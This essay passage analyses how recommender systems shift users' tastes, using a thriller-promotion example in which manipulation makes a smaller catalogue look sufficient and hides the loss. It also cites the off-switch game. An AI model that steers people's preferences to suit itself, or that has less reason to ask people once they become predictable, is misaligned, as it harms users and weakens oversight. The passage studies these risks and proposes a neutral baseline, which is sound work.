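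Comparing expected taste states can miss large influences on a user. Suppose a system pushes a moderate user towards one political extreme or the other with equal probability. His expected position is still in the middle, so the comparison would show no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the probabilities of all his possible tastes.

Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch. They have run no experiments on it, and they leave open how large the limits should be, how to measure distances between tastes and which baseline to use. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone with an addiction, whose tastes would develop badly if left alone. To choose a baseline, a designer therefore still has to judge which tastes are better, though the framework makes that judgement explicit.

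### A menu that looks large enough

Influence also makes it harder to measure what options are worth. Suppose a viewer wants a thriller on 60% of evenings and a documentary on the rest, and a film scores 1 if he wants it and 0 if he doesn't. A catalogue with both kinds is worth 1 to him and one with only thrillers is worth 0.6, so the flexibility value of the larger catalogue is 0.4. If the service then promotes thrillers until he wants one on 95% of evenings, the flexibility value falls to 0.05.

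| | Before the promotion | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Thrillers only | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Thrillers and documentaries | 1 | 1 |
| Flexibility value | 0.4 | 0.05 |

If keeping the documentaries costs 0.1 an evening, the service would have kept them before the promotion but will drop them now. The smaller catalogue now looks nearly sufficient, although it contains no new films. Dropping the documentaries still loses 0.4, judged by the tastes the viewer would have had without the promotion.

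His behaviour would not reveal the problem, because he would watch documentaries about as rarely as he now expects to. He would therefore pass the tests that Ahn and Sarver use to find people who mispredict their own tastes. A service that charged extra for its larger catalogue could instead raise the flexibility value to 0.5 by making his choice of film as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Waiting to learn what people want can mislead in the same way, because the system can meanwhile shift their tastes toward the options it already has.

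A system's uncertainty about what a person wants isn't a reliable safeguard either. Kanwal and Tran want a system to keep options open while it is uncertain, and they recognise that this must include preserving the person's capacity to develop new tastes. But the promotion that made the viewer want thrillers also made him easier to predict. A system guided only by its own uncertainty would then have less reason to keep the documentaries and, like the robot in the off-switch game, less reason to ask him.

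The service could instead value its catalogue by the tastes viewers have when it doesn't promote anything. To measure them, it could give a random group of new viewers a plain list of films and record what they watch. If they also moved towards thrillers, the change would be drift that the service only needed to track, as the shopper tracked her liking for bananas. If they still chose documentaries on 40% of evenings, the service's own promotion would be what had led its other viewers to settle for thrillers.
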